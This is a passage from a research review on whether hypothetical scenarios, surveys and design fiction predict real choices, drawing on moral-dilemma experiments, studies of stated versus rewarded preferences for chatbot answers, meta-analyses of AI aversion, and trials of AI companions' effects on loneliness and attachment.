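Critics also pointed out that one significant result and one non-significant one do not prove a difference. In *Should Trolleys Be Scared of Mice?*, Bostyn and Roets (2019) accept that their study was too small to show that the dilemmas predicted real choices less well than imaginary ones. They may also have missed a weak link between people's answers to the dilemmas and their real choices.

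Later experiments suggest that there is a link between people's answers and their behaviour. For *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys*, Bostyn's team had 794 people decide whether two volunteers or a third would receive a painful shock. The volunteers were again working with the researchers, but this time the shocks were real. According to the paper, answers to written dilemmas moderately predicted what people did, although Bostyn calls the connection "only very modest" in *What a real-life 'trolley problem' reveals about morality*.

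Each person then faced the same choice again, and about a third switched, mostly to spread the pain more fairly. Bostyn reports that the first decision did not predict the second. This is possible even though two thirds of people repeated their choice. If 79% of people choose a given option in each round, and each person's two choices are unrelated, about a third will switch (2 × 0.79 × 0.21 ≈ 0.33). If one real decision does not predict another made minutes later, a scenario is unlikely to predict a single real decision well.

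Dickinson (2026), in *Consequential Ethical Dilemmas*, recruited 301 people who had answered written trolley dilemmas four to five years earlier and let them decide which other participants would lose a $1 bonus. Those who had always chosen the least harmful outcome on paper were more likely to do so with the bonuses. However, the personality traits that had predicted their answers on paper did not predict their real choices in the same way. People who did well on a test of careful thinking were less likely to minimise harm consistently on paper but more likely to do so with real money. The stake was only one dollar, so the study is weak evidence about decisions where people could lose much more.

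Hypothetical answers sometimes make people look more willing to intervene than they are. In an experiment by Colman and colleagues, participants could make one child at a Ugandan orphanage lose a meal to save five others from losing theirs. Among British participants, 91% said they would intervene and 80% did. Among Chinese participants, 73% said they would and 49% did. Bostyn and Roets object that these were extra meals, which the children would not have had without the experiment, and that the decision took effect weeks later on another continent. That may explain why people intervened less often than the hypothetical answers suggested, but because the gap can run in either direction, researchers cannot correct a moral survey by adding or subtracting a standard amount.

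### Why some answers carry over

Sorting these results by level, order and drivers shows that the level was the least reliable.

| Decision | Level | Order | Drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss citizenship, best format | 21% rejection predicted, 37% real | Fairly good match | Features of applicants matched closely |
| Donating social media data | 62% consented, 21% donated; the survey gave ratings, not a predicted share | Weak match between the most willing people and the donors | Characteristics of people differed; features of the request untested |
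| Keeping money while someone gets shocks | £1.53 imagined, £12.52 real | Reversed | Untested |
| Redirecting a shock between mice | 66% imagined, 84% real | Same majority choice | Personality did not predict the real choice |
| Redirecting the loss of meals | British 91% and 73% Chinese imagined, 80% and 49% real | Same majority for British participants, not for Chinese | British participants intervened more in both versions |

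Effort explains much of the data donation result. Kaiser and Wilson (2019), in *The Campbell Paradigm as a Behavior-Predictive Reinterpretation of the Classical Tripartite Model*, argue that behaviour depends on both a person's attitude and how hard it is to act on it. Suppose that Anna's enthusiasm for donating data is 6 and Béla's is 9, and that people act when their enthusiasm exceeds the effort required. If saying yes takes an effort of 2, both say yes. If uploading takes 8 for everyone, only Béla donates, so the survey overestimates how many people donate but still ranks them correctly. But if uploading takes 5 for Anna, because she is good with computers, and 10 for Béla, then Anna donates and he does not. Computer skills then determine who donates, although they had no effect on who was willing. This would explain why education mattered only in the real Hungarian study.

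Personal risk is a less certain explanation for the gap between willingness and behaviour. Kmetty and Stefkovics suggest that intentions predict behaviour poorly when people see an act as risky, and sharing private data is risky. Yet worry about data collection had a smaller estimated effect on real donations than on willingness to donate. People seem to have considered the risk when they answered the survey but overlooked the work involved in donating.

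Social pressure to give a respectable answer probably has more influence when the respectable act would require a sacrifice. Möller and Petzold, in *When Do Factorial Survey Experiments Predict Real Behavior?*, reviewed 16 studies that compared vignettes with behaviour. Where acting required little sacrifice or social norms were weak, vignettes often identified what drove the behaviour but overstated its level. Where norms were strong and the sacrifice was large, as with discrimination in hiring, they got both the drivers and the level wrong. The Swiss votes fit this pattern despite their sensitive subject, because rejecting an applicant in secret had no consequences for the voter. The shock experiment fits too, since keeping the money was shameful and giving it up was expensive. But Möller and Petzold based their explanation on existing results, so it still needs testing on new studies.

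Answers may also match behaviour better when the decision is familiar. Hainmueller and colleagues analysed only respondents who said they had voted in such referendums, whereas hardly anyone has had to choose which mouse gets a shock. Bostyn and colleagues suggest that people misjudge what they would do in situations they have never experienced. This is plausible, but none of these studies varied familiarity on its own, and the familiar decision also demanded less of the person making it.

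It also helps if the scenario resembles the real decision in certain respects. In Hungary, the vignettes that offered about the same payment as the real study were slightly better than the full set at predicting how far people would get. But the Swiss paragraph that looked most like the leaflet did badly. In *The outlandish, the realistic, and the real* (2014), Gold, Pulford and Colman compared moral judgements about a runaway train, an imagined game show and the same game show staged for real. They asked whether a player or a member of the audience had more reason to press a button that would shift the harm. Judgements of the real show leaned the same way as those about the train, but those of the imagined show leaned the other way. A scenario can evidently have the same setting as a real decision and still leave out what influences people when they make it.

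### The home assistant as a hard case

Some questions about the home assistant are easy by these standards. Suppose the father has to choose on the set-up screen between a weekly summary for his daughter and an immediate alert. A researcher could show him both descriptions side by side beforehand and ask which he would tick. In both cases, ticking a box takes no effort, he can do it in private, and the wording can be identical. The Swiss results suggest that such a survey could show fairly accurately which features affect the choice, if the respondents will actually have to make it. They give less reason to trust the survey's estimate of how many people will choose the alert.

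The questions in design fiction are usually harder. A film about the alert brings up two strong norms, respecting an old man's privacy and looking after him. A viewer can uphold the first by saying that the assistant must always ask the father first, without giving anything up. At home, the daughter who follows that principle has an anxious evening whenever he does not reply. Like the people with £20, she has to weigh someone else's interests against something she wants for herself, and a short scenario may make what she wants seem less important than it is.

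The viewer would also be deciding about her own father, while the film shows her a stranger's. In *Discrepancies between Judgment and Choice of Action in Moral Dilemmas*, Tassy, Oullier and colleagues (2013) gave 240 people 24 dilemmas and asked either whether an act was acceptable or whether they would do it. A close relationship with the potential victim influenced what people said they would do more than what they judged acceptable. A viewer might likewise want one rule for every family but pick a different setting for her own. If the developer wants to know what customers will choose, the interviewer has to ask about that choice. Asking what is acceptable is better for finding out whether customers will resent the assistant for telling their relatives, and a record of who left the alert on would be a poor check on those answers.

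Effort makes such records hard to interpret. In the Hungarian study, people who did nothing donated nothing, but with the home assistant, the result of doing nothing depends on the default setting. If the alert is on by default, a father who dislikes it but cannot find the right menu will look like a satisfied user. If it is off, a daughter who wanted it may never get round to turning it on. A film in which the characters change a setting by asking aloud leaves out this effort, which is a likely reason for viewers' reactions to differ from their later behaviour.

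Families will also face the decision more than once. After an alert has caused a row, the daughter may turn it off to make peace, as people in the shock experiment changed their choice after seeing who suffered. A film shown once cannot capture this. When the product is an AI therapist or a system that prescribes medicine without a doctor, viewers may never have made a comparable decision, so a researcher cannot recruit people who have already made it in real life, as Hainmueller and colleagues did.

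## What people say they want from AI and what they reward

Now that people use chatbots, researchers can compare what people say they want from AI with what they reward when a real system answers them. The studies that do this used surveys, written instructions and vignettes, and none used design fiction. They are still more relevant than the studies of citizenship votes or electric shocks, because their participants were judging AI.

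### Priorities on sliders, then real answers

The most detailed comparison is *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026), which examines whether people reward the qualities they say they care about. It reanalyses data on 1,396 people in 35 countries from PRISM, a public dataset that Kirk and colleagues collected from online workers in late 2023. PRISM includes samples matched to the populations of the United States and the United Kingdom.

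Before talking to any models, participants rated from 0 to 100 how important it was to them that an AI language model had certain qualities, such as being factual or safe. They then held a median of six conversations each. Some were about anything they liked, and others were about their values or a controversial topic. Up to four models answered the opening message of each conversation, and the participant scored every answer from 1 to 100. In total, participants scored 29,347 answers from 21 models. After each conversation, they said how much seven of the qualities had mattered when they picked their favourite opening answer.

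| Quality | Average importance before the conversations | Average importance in choosing the favourite answer |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful and relevant | 89.6 | 82.6 |
| Factual and informative | 88.7 | 79.4 |
| Well written and coherent | 86.8 | 82.6 |
| Safe | 80.5 | 72.1 |
| Gives several viewpoints | 76.0 | 66.0 |
| Creative and inspiring | 69.8 | 62.1 |
| Reflects my values | 54.2 | 67.0 |

The order barely changed for the group as a whole. The main exception is "reflects my values", which came last in the survey but fifth in the choices. Participants marked this quality as not applicable in 21% of the conversations with no set topic, so its average leaves out many cases where values probably didn't matter. The match is mildly encouraging for anyone who wants to know what people in general put first. But both columns contain people's own accounts of what matters to them, and the same habits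 of speech could produce both.

A harder test is whether people who care more than others about a quality also reward it more. The raw slider ratings are poorly suited to this test because most people rated nearly everything as important. Chen and colleagues therefore calculated relative priorities by subtracting each person's average from their seven ratings and dividing by the spread of those ratings. Someone who rates factual answers 95 and everything else 85 is putting facts first, even though all her ratings are high. Thirty-three people gave all seven qualities the same rating, so they had no relative priorities to test.

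### What the ratings rewarded

To find out what people rewarded, Chen and colleagues compared answers to the same message. In simplified form, their model of a rating *s* is

*s* = *α* + Σ *β*ₖ*x*ₖ + *μ* + *π* + *ε*.

Each conversation has its own *α*, which accounts for differences between harsh and generous raters and between easy and hard questions. Each *x*ₖ is a feature of the answer's text, such as its length, and *β*ₖ is the change in rating points associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in that feature. The terms *μ* and *π* account for which model wrote the answer and where the answer appeared on the screen, and *ε* is the remaining variation.

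Length had the largest weight. An answer one standard deviation longer than the others scored 5.56 points higher. Relevance to the message added 3.69 points, lists and headings 1.93, and coherence 1.58, while refusals and phrases such as "as an AI" lowered the score by 2.14 points. Cautionary phrases made almost no difference (0.05 points), although participants had rated the importance of safety at 80.5 on average.

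The survey had no questions about length, formatting or refusals. Yet the five features it left out explained at least as much of the variation in ratings as the seven that Chen and colleagues had designed to match its questions. A survey can only measure the qualities its author thought of. Similarly, if the characters in a design fiction never mention how long the home assistant's messages are, readers' reactions won't show how much they care about length.

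These weights don't show that padding an answer would raise its score, because longer answers may also contain more information. Later in the conversations, participants compared two answers from the same model, which removes many other differences. Longer answers still tended to get higher ratings, but the weight was only 1.84 points.

The conversations date from 2023. The researchers had capped the length of the answers, and the median answer had 57 words. People who wanted slightly longer answers then may well want shorter ones from an assistant that now writes several pages. The scores are also first impressions, and people can give high scores to answers that merely flatter them.

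### Whether priorities and ratings match

Chen and colleagues then let the weight on each quality vary with the person's priorities. They replaced *β*ₖ with *β*ₖ + *γ*ₖ*S*ₖ, where *S*ₖ is how highly the person ranks that quality relative to the other six. If *γ*ₖ is zero, people who care more about the quality reward it no more than others do.

To measure how much of each quality an answer had, they first used one text feature per quality. For example, they used cautionary phrases for safety, numbers and capitalised words for being factual, and varied vocabulary for creativity. The average *γ* for the seven qualities was 0.09 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.08 to 0.25. By this measure, people's priorities had no detectable connection with what they rewarded.

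They then measured the same qualities in two other ways. The first combined all 12 text features, giving most weight to those that best predicted how participants had described their favourite answers. The second used only other participants' opinions of the model that wrote the answer. If they found a model's answers especially safe, every answer from that model counted as safe.

| How Chen and colleagues measured a quality | Average *γ*, each measure tested alone | Average *γ*, all three tested together |
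|---|---|---|
| One text feature designed to match it | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| Twelve text features combined | 0.42 | 0.33 |
| Other participants' opinions of the model | 0.93 | 0.85 |

Priorities and ratings did match when models were measured by other people's opinions of them. People who put safety first gave relatively higher scores to models that others considered safe. This result differed from the one for single text features by more than chance would explain. The result for combined features fell between the two and did not differ clearly from either.

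The first test probably came out as it did because the text features were poor measures, not because people don't know what they want. The number of cautionary phrases in an answer was almost unrelated to how safe participants found it, and its use of numbers and capitalised words was almost unrelated to how factual they found it. Participants did find longer answers more factual.

The opinions of other participants are also an imperfect measure. Models that people liked for one quality tended to be liked for all of them, with an average correlation of 0.92 between qualities across the 21 models. When Chen and colleagues removed this general popularity, the average *γ* fell to 0.29, still clearly above zero. When they deliberately paired each priority with the wrong quality, the average was −0.06. This suggests that people's priorities do relate to specific qualities, but only weakly. Even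 0.93 points is small when the median gap between the highest and lowest score in a conversation was 52. Averaging many people's opinions also gives a steadier measure than counting phrases, which may explain some of its advantage.

After a design fiction study, designers face the same problem of translating what people say they value into specific behaviour. A viewer of the film about the home assistant may sincerely say that privacy matters most to her, but the designers still have to decide which behaviour counts as private. They might replace three alerts a week with one weekly summary because it sends fewer messages, but she may find a written record of her father's whole week more intrusive.

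### Requests and reasons

After each conversation, participants could also comment in their own words. Chen and colleagues wrote rules to pick out comments asking for shorter or longer answers. By this count, 7% of people asked for shorter answers at least once and 24% asked for longer ones.

The more often people asked for shorter answers, the less they rewarded length. For each rated conversation, Chen and colleagues took the share of the person's other conversations in which they had asked for shorter answers and subtracted the share in which they had asked for longer ones. The weight on length fell by 6.16 points for each increase of 1 in this difference. Someone who asked for shorter answers in half of their other conversations, and never for longer ones, would have a weight of roughly 2.5 instead of 5.56. The relationship was weaker but still clear when Chen and colleagues used only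 earlier conversations, so it does not depend on people explaining their ratings afterwards. People's relative priorities among the seven qualities had no detectable relationship with the weight on length.

Asking about concrete features would probably help design fiction researchers, but these participants had just read real answers. Someone who asks for a shorter answer after reading a long one is drawing on an experience that viewers of a film haven't had. The finding also came from an analysis that Chen and colleagues added after writing their plan, and it covers only length. A similar test of comments about formatting gave an uncertain result. Their rules for identifying requests caught only about a fifth of those that a human reader found, and roughly a quarter of the comments the rules flagged were mistakes.

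Participants' reasons for their choices were less informative about concrete features. People who said they had chosen an answer because it was factual usually also rated it as factual, with a standardised association of 0.55. The association between a reason and the text feature meant to match it was only 0.03, and the association between a reason and length was 0.05. Participants may still have been right about their reasons, because "I chose it because it was helpful" can accurately describe how an answer seemed without identifying what made it seem that way. Interviewers who ask viewers of a design fiction why they liked a behaviour can expect the same kind of answer.

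### Predicting what one person will prefer

Chen and colleagues tested whether stated preferences could be used to tailor an assistant to each user. In conversations set aside for testing, they predicted which of two answers a person had scored higher. A pooled model, which treats everyone alike, was right 65.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

They then added different kinds of personal information. None of their four ways of using stated priorities detectably improved the predictions. Demographic details and experience with AI made them worse by 0.55 percentage points. People's comments in other conversations and their past liking for particular models each gave the largest gain, 0.13 points, although the second result could easily be due to chance. Switching to a more flexible pooled model with no personal information gained 1.11 points.

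But people differ in what they want. Chen and colleagues estimate that the weight on length averages 0.23, with a standard deviation of 0.17 between people. If the weights follow a bell curve, about 9% of people prefer shorter answers when everything else is equal. It is hard to identify these people. When Chen and colleagues split each person's conversations in half and estimated their weights separately from each half, the two sets of estimates had an average correlation of 0.02. Their simulations produced similarly low correlations even with stable differences of the estimated size built in, so six conversations are too few to estimate a person's weights reliably.

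Two related studies also found that personal information added little. Chen and colleagues report that PRISM-X, which Kirk and colleagues published in 2026, brought back 530 of the original participants after two years. Training a model further on one person's preferences gave only marginal gains over training it on everyone's. In LiteraryTaste, a 2025 study by Chung and colleagues, 60 readers described their taste in reading and then each made 100 choices between pairs of creative texts. Their descriptions were of limited use in modelling their choices. PRISM collected far fewer choices from most people, so a shortage of data is a less convincing explanation for the LiteraryTaste result. Perhaps saying that you like vivid prose, like saying in PRISM that you like safe answers, predicts little because many different texts could fit the description.

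For the home assistant, these results favour using stated preferences to choose a default for everyone rather than to guess what each family wants. But they come from ratings of text. People could disagree more sharply about whether an assistant may tell a daughter about her father's medicine than about how long an answer should be. If so, asking each person directly might predict their choice better than it did for text.

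### Telling an AI agent or showing it

In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) asked people to turn their preferences into instructions, which PRISM participants never had to do. The paper gives the example of a traveller who tells an AI agent to buy the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington and ends up with a non-refundable ticket and an extremely long layover. The traveller would have rejected that flight on sight but didn't think to rule it out.

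In Ellis and Huang's experiment, 267 Americans chose between two lotteries 13 times. They then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose between similar lotteries for them, and they could look back at their own choices as they wrote. Finally, they made 13 new choices themselves. For each participant, the researchers gave one AI agent the first 13 choices and another the instructions, then checked how many of the new choices each agent predicted. The agents' decisions could determine participants' bonuses, so participants had good reason to take care.

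The agent with the choices was right 74% of the time and the agent with the instructions 71%. The difference is statistically significant but small, about 0.4 of a choice in 13. The first agent needed only two choices to match the agent with the written instructions.

The instructions fell short mainly because people found them hard to write. When Ellis and Huang had an AI write instructions for the same task, agents that followed them did about as well as agents that had the choices, so words could convey the preferences. About half of the participants communicated better through choices, a quarter through instructions, and a quarter equally well with both. When participants had to pick one of the two agents to act for them, they picked the better one no more often than chance.

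This doesn't necessarily conflict with PRISM, where a person's past ratings hardly helped to predict their later ones. Ellis and Huang compared two kinds of personal information with each other, whereas Chen and colleagues measured how much personal information improves predictions already based on what most people like. Part of the 74% must also come from choices that almost anyone would make, because some pairs included a lottery that was plainly better. Lotteries are simpler than answers because they differ only in their prizes and probabilities, so two choices can reveal a lot about someone's attitude to risk.

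The result supports asking people to choose between specific options, as the storyboard study of assistants did, rather than asking what they want in general. It doesn't show that imaginary choices would work as well, because the lottery choices had real stakes and participants, unlike viewers of a film, could see everything that mattered about each option.

### Aversion to AI and how researchers measure it

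A much larger body of research compares how people respond to AI and to humans doing the same job. Responding less favourably to the AI is called AI aversion, and responding more favourably is called AI appreciation. Most of this research uses written descriptions of imaginary situations, so it can help show whether such descriptions exaggerate people's dislike of AI.

*Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025) combined 440 results from 76,142 people. On average, people responded slightly less favourably to AI than to humans (*d* = −0.21, or about a fifth of a standard deviation). If responses follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen response to AI would still be more favourable than a randomly chosen response to a human about 44% of the time.

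Results also vary widely around the average, depending on the situation. A new study could be expected to find anything from −1.20, a very strong aversion, to 0.78, a strong appreciation. How much the AI decides by itself seems to matter. Aversion was −0.28 when the AI had extensive autonomy and −0.05 when its autonomy was limited. The American teenagers who wanted a doctor to check an AI's prescriptions expressed a widespread preference, at least among people who answer researchers' questions.

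Zehnle and colleagues also report "overall shrinking effect sizes with greater ecological validity", which suggests that aversion is partly a product of artificial studies. If so, reactions to an imaginary AI would tend to be too negative. The analysis they posted online, *Descriptive Statistics*, includes four relevant comparisons. The *p*-value in the last column is the probability of a difference at least this large if the feature made no difference.

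| Feature of the study | Results with it | Aversion with it | Aversion without it | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incentive-compatible | 52 | −0.16 | −0.22 | 0.54 |
| Measured behaviour | 67 | −0.14 | −0.23 | 0.29 |
| Took place in the field | 21 | −0.25 | −0.21 | 0.80 |
| Presented more than text | 43 | −0.26 | −0.20 | 0.68 |

None of the four differences is statistically significant. Incentives and measured behaviour were associated with less aversion, as Zehnle and colleagues' claim implies, but field settings and richer material were associated with slightly more. There could still be an overall trend across the features, but the posted analysis doesn't test them together, and it is hard to see a clear trend in small differences that point in both directions.

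Aversion is statistically significant in studies without incentives but not in studies with them. That doesn't prove the two kinds of study differ, for the reason critics gave about the experiment with mice. The comparisons are also too imprecise to show that realism makes no difference. For measured behaviour, the plausible range runs from slightly more aversion to none. The comparison between text and richer material is closest to design fiction, but it rests on only 43 results, so it can't show whether a film would make people more or less averse than a paragraph would.

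*Automated Versus Human Agents* (Gelbrich, Roschk and colleagues, 2026) offers stronger evidence that behaviour differs from what people say. It combines 943 results from 327 studies of customers dealing with robots, chatbots and algorithms. About 30% of the studies involved real interactions, and the rest used scenarios. The table gives the average correlations, where a negative number means people responded less favourably to the machine than to a human.

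| Response to the machine or human | Results | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| How warm it seemed | 66 | −0.23 |
| How competent it seemed | 88 | −0.14 |
| Overall opinion of it | 154 | −0.19 |
| What people intended to do | 42 | −0.22 |
| What people did | 51 | −0.02 |

Gelbrich and colleagues conclude that customers may be sceptical of machines but still choose them, or buy from them, about as readily as they do with human staff. Customers' intentions were as negative as their opinions, but their behaviour was close to neutral. This gap is just as wide among algorithms alone, at −0.25 for intentions and −0.03 for behaviour. The type of machine therefore doesn't seem to explain it, even though 48 of the 51 results for behaviour came from algorithms, which people dislike less than robots on average.

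The results for intentions and behaviour come largely from different studies, with different tasks and participants, so they don't show that the people who said they would avoid an algorithm went on to use it. To show that, researchers would have to ask people what they intend to do and then track what those same people do, as Kmetty and Stefkovics did with data donation.

### Why the reviews disagree

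Qin and colleagues (2025) seem to have found the opposite in *AI aversion or appreciation?*, which combines 442 results from 163 studies. They report that appreciation of AI is stronger in people's attitudes than in their behaviour.

Their main finding is that people prefer AI (average *d* = 0.27) when it seems more capable than a human and the task doesn't seem to require attention to the individual. If either condition fails, people prefer the human (average *d* = −0.50). MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025) gives detecting fraud and sorting large sets of data as examples of tasks where people tend to favour AI, and therapy, job interviews and medical diagnosis as examples where they resist it. The home assistant does both kinds of work. A reliable machine can notice that a tablet is still in its box, but whether a daughter should know about it depends on the family.

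This division could reconcile the reviews. Suppose that attitudes are more extreme than behaviour in both directions, because convenience, habit and other influences weaken the effect of attitudes on what people do. With invented numbers, attitudes might average 0.30 and behaviour 0.15 in situations that favour AI, and −0.50 and −0.25 in all other situations. If a quarter of the results come from situations that favour AI, attitudes average −0.30 overall and behaviour −0.15. A reviewer who pools everything will then find less aversion in behaviour than in attitudes, as Gelbrich and colleagues did, while a reviewer who looks only at the situations that favour AI will find less appreciation in behaviour, as Qin and colleagues did.

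This explanation holds only if Qin and colleagues' result comes mainly from situations that favour AI. If attitudes were more positive than behaviour in every situation, the reviews would conflict. Nobody has yet tested the explanation by measuring attitudes and behaviour towards the same system, both in situations that favour AI and in situations that don't.

The reviewers may also mean different things by behaviour. Gelbrich and colleagues separated intentions from actions and found a large gap between them. In the supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?*, Qin and colleagues divide outcomes into behaviours and attitudes, with no category for intentions. If they counted "I would use it" as behaviour, that would make behaviour look more negative. Zehnle and colleagues class 131 results as behavioural responses, but only 67 of their results come from measures of actual behaviour, so at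 least 64 of the behavioural responses must be something else, probably stated intentions.

Work on tourism suggests that the gap may also depend on the industry. Peng, Sun and colleagues describe an "intention bottleneck", according to a summary from NUAA, a university in Nanjing. Travellers had neutral opinions of AI but did not choose it. A traveller can usually find a human guide, whereas a customer on a shop's website may have only the chatbot. Behaviour will look more favourable to AI wherever avoiding it takes effort, as with an alert that is on by default.

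Zehnle and colleagues agree with Qin and colleagues that people are less favourable to AI when the same person judges both the AI and the human. In Zehnle and colleagues' analysis, aversion was −0.38 in such studies and −0.19 when different people judged each. A design fiction normally presents only the machine, so viewers may approve of the home assistant and still prefer a weekly call from a nurse. To find out whether families would choose the assistant over the nurse, a researcher has to show them both.

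Aversion has also varied more over time than with any difference in method that Zehnle and colleagues tested. The average was −0.33 in studies published before 2010, −0.47 in 2010–14, −0.42 in 2015–19 and −0.12 from 2020 on. Judgements of competence and performance changed most, from −0.51 in the earliest studies to 0.02 in the latest. Feelings (−0.17) and behavioural responses (−0.19) were still somewhat negative in the latest studies. Gelbrich and colleagues also found improved responses to chatbots and algorithms, but not to robots.

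Some of this shift may reflect changes in what researchers studied, since vignettes written in 2012 and 2022 described different systems and tasks. The studies in these reviews date from 2023 at the latest, so they mostly predate people's everyday experience of current chatbots. Even so, an honest answer about AI in 2016 could have been a poor forecast of the same person's view six years later. People responding to a design fiction set in 2045 have to predict their views much further ahead, about a technology they may have used for years by then.

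## How using a system changes what people want from it

A viewer who says after watching the film that she would keep the home assistant's alerts on is predicting her own feelings, and she may be wrong. Or her answer may be accurate when she gives it, but a year of alerts may change what she wants. If she then gives a different answer, a researcher who has only the two answers can't tell which happened.

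### Predicting one's own feelings

Psychologists call the prediction of one's own future feelings affective forecasting. People usually know whether an event will please or upset them, but they tend to overestimate how strong the feeling will be and how long it will last. This is partly because they get used to things faster than they expect, and partly because they focus on one feature of the imagined event and forget what else will be happening. Design fiction encourages this error, because a film about an alert makes the alert the most important event of the day. A daughter who watches the film may expect to dread every alert, but in real life each one will arrive among dozens of other messages, and by spring she may simply text her father and go back to work.

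People can also expect too little. They avoid deep conversations with people they hardly know because they expect the other person to have little interest, but when they have one, they feel happier and more connected than they predicted. De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024) cite these findings in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* and test whether people make the same mistake about AI companions, chatbots that offer friendship or romance.

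In April 2023, participants spent 15 minutes on one randomly assigned activity. They first predicted how lonely and disconnected they would feel afterwards, then rated how they actually felt. The table gives the combined scores on a 100-point scale, where higher means lonelier.

| Activity | People | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talking to another participant | 46 | 36 | 33 |
| Talking to an AI companion | 54 | 44 | 34 |
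| Watching YouTube | 37 | 45 | 37 |
| Doing nothing | 58 | 61 | 64 |

People underestimated how much better they would feel after talking to the AI, but they made nearly as large a mistake about YouTube, so the error was not specific to AI. Their predictions about talking to another person and about doing nothing were not significantly wrong.

The predicted order of the four activities matched the actual order, but the predicted advantage of a person over the AI was about seven points and the actual advantage was less than two. A difference that small can't establish a ranking with groups of this size. The researchers excluded 305 of their 601 recruits for failing comprehension checks, mostly because of one confusing question, but the results were similar when they kept those people in.

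A year later, De Freitas and colleagues ran a study that comes closer to design fiction. They showed 246 people a screenshot of a companion app and asked them to imagine using it for 15 minutes a day for a week. Another group used the app, and 314 completed all seven days. The first group predicted an average reduction in loneliness of 4.4 points per session, and the actual reduction was 5.9.

The paper reports this as another underestimate, but the evidence is weak. The difference is significant only in a test that pools all the days and treats seven reports from one person as if they came from seven people. The main analysis, which allows for repeated reports, found no significant difference (*p* = 0.17), and neither did the comparisons for single days. People who had seen only a screenshot predicted the average to within two points. De Freitas and colleagues suggest that this was because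 ChatGPT had raised expectations since the first study. The people who made the predictions were not the ones who used the app, so the result doesn't show whether any of them could have predicted their own feelings. Nearly a quarter of those who started using the app dropped out, and they may have liked it less than those who stayed.

Expectations may also affect the feelings people are trying to predict. Rutledge (2025), in *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence*, found that people were happier after talking to a chatbot than after writing in a journal. A computer model of the conversations linked their happiness to gaps between the emotional tone they expected and the tone they got. If the same applies to home assistants, a film that makes the assistant look wonderful could leave viewers less happy with the real one.

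A week may also be too short for feelings to settle. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues followed 2,028 British adults who talked to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers altered the model's internal activity to make five versions, ranging from one that was cold and formal to one that acted very eager for a relationship, and assigned each participant to one version.

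In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points higher than the formal ones for engagement, on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to four points, because ratings of the relationship-seeking versions fell by 0.17 points per session while ratings of the formal ones rose by 0.19. At that rate, the formal versions would have moved ahead a little over two weeks later, but the trial ended before then. Ratings of helpfulness hardly differed between the versions and stayed steady throughout.

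The order suggested by first impressions therefore held for four weeks, but the difference was smaller than they suggested. First impressions were a more reliable guide to whether the AI was useful than to whether it was pleasant company. A viewer of the film might likewise judge more accurately whether the home assistant would help her keep track of tablets than whether she would keep enjoying its jokes.

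### How use affects the next choice

In two experiments reported in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026), participants recalled an emotional experience and said whether they would rather discuss it with an AI or with another participant, who was a stranger. The researchers then randomly assigned them to one or the other, regardless of their choice, for a five-minute text chat. Both the AIs and the human listeners had instructions to be supportive. Afterwards, the 944 people included in the analysis said which they would choose for a similar conversation in future.

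| Partner they were given | Chose AI before | Chose AI for the future |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 68% | 70% |
| Human stranger | 62% | 46% |

Shi and colleagues emphasise the last column and conclude that talking to an AI makes people more willing to choose it again. This is true compared with talking to a stranger. But the paper's counts of initial choices, which give the middle column, show that most of the gap arose because people who had talked to a stranger became less likely to choose AI. The before-and-after changes are less certain than the difference between the two randomly assigned groups, because the two questions were slightly different. The first concerned the experience people had just recalled, and the second concerned a future one.

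People seem to have changed their minds partly because they had been wrong about strangers. Those who chose the AI had expected a human listener to be much more judgemental, but people who talked to a human rated their listener as far less judgemental than they had predicted. But people who had wanted a human and got one received less emotional support than they had expected.

In this setting, people's first choice still predicted something about how they judged the AI in use, even though five minutes of use could change that preference. People who had asked for the AI enjoyed talking to it more, and felt it showed more empathy, than people who got it against their wishes. An automated analysis found no difference in empathy between the AI's messages to the two groups. Getting one's wish does not seem to explain this by itself, because people who had asked for a human enjoyed talking to one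 no more than people who had asked for the AI did. AI support received higher ratings than human support only among people who had chosen AI.

Longer use had a similar effect when the conversations were personal. Shi and colleagues, working with OpenAI, asked people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, and analysed the 981 who did. Among those assigned personal topics, the share who said they would choose AI for discussing personal issues rose from 32% to 43%. It rose from 25% to 34% among people who could talk about anything, and fell slightly, from 20% to 19%, among those assigned impersonal topics. The groups differed at the start, although the analysis adjusted for this. All these figures reflect what people said they would do, and nobody recorded whether they stopped confiding in their friends.

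These changes could just mean that people had learned what AI is like, which may also explain part of the decline in aversion to AI over the years. Learning explains the results of the British trial less convincingly. People in the trial felt sadder each week when conversations ended, especially with the relationship-seeking versions, although they also felt less understood by the AI over time. A month with a relationship-seeking version also increased people's intention to seek AI companionship by about six points out of 100, compared with a month with a formal version. A single conversation had no such effect a month later.

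Over time, 23% of participants liked the AI less but wanted it more, which Kirk and colleagues describe as a separation of wanting from liking. It was more common for both to increase, as they did for 45% of participants. If someone in the 23% had said at the start that she did not want an AI companion, her later attachment would be weak evidence that she had been wrong.

### Preferences that form in the answering

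Many psychologists think that in new situations, people turn their general values into specific preferences by thinking about the question. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) summarises this view, citing the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff. Hardly anyone, for example, has a ready-made opinion on how many minutes an assistant should wait before telling a daughter about a missed tablet. A participant has to form one from her values, her memories and whatever the question brings to mind.

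The wording of the question therefore affects what she thinks of when she answers. If the researcher asks how much privacy her father deserves, she may remember the time he complained about nosy neighbours and choose a long delay. She may just as sincerely choose a short delay if the question is how soon she should hear about a missed heart tablet, because she may then think of an ambulance.

The theory does not imply that people can be talked into any preference. Her father may hate people discussing his health behind his back, however the researcher words the question. The weak relationship that Chen and colleagues found between priorities and ratings in PRISM also suggests that people had not simply invented their priorities on the spot. People are more likely to construct preferences when several values conflict and they have never had to weigh them, as is the case for much of what researchers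 ask about with design fiction.

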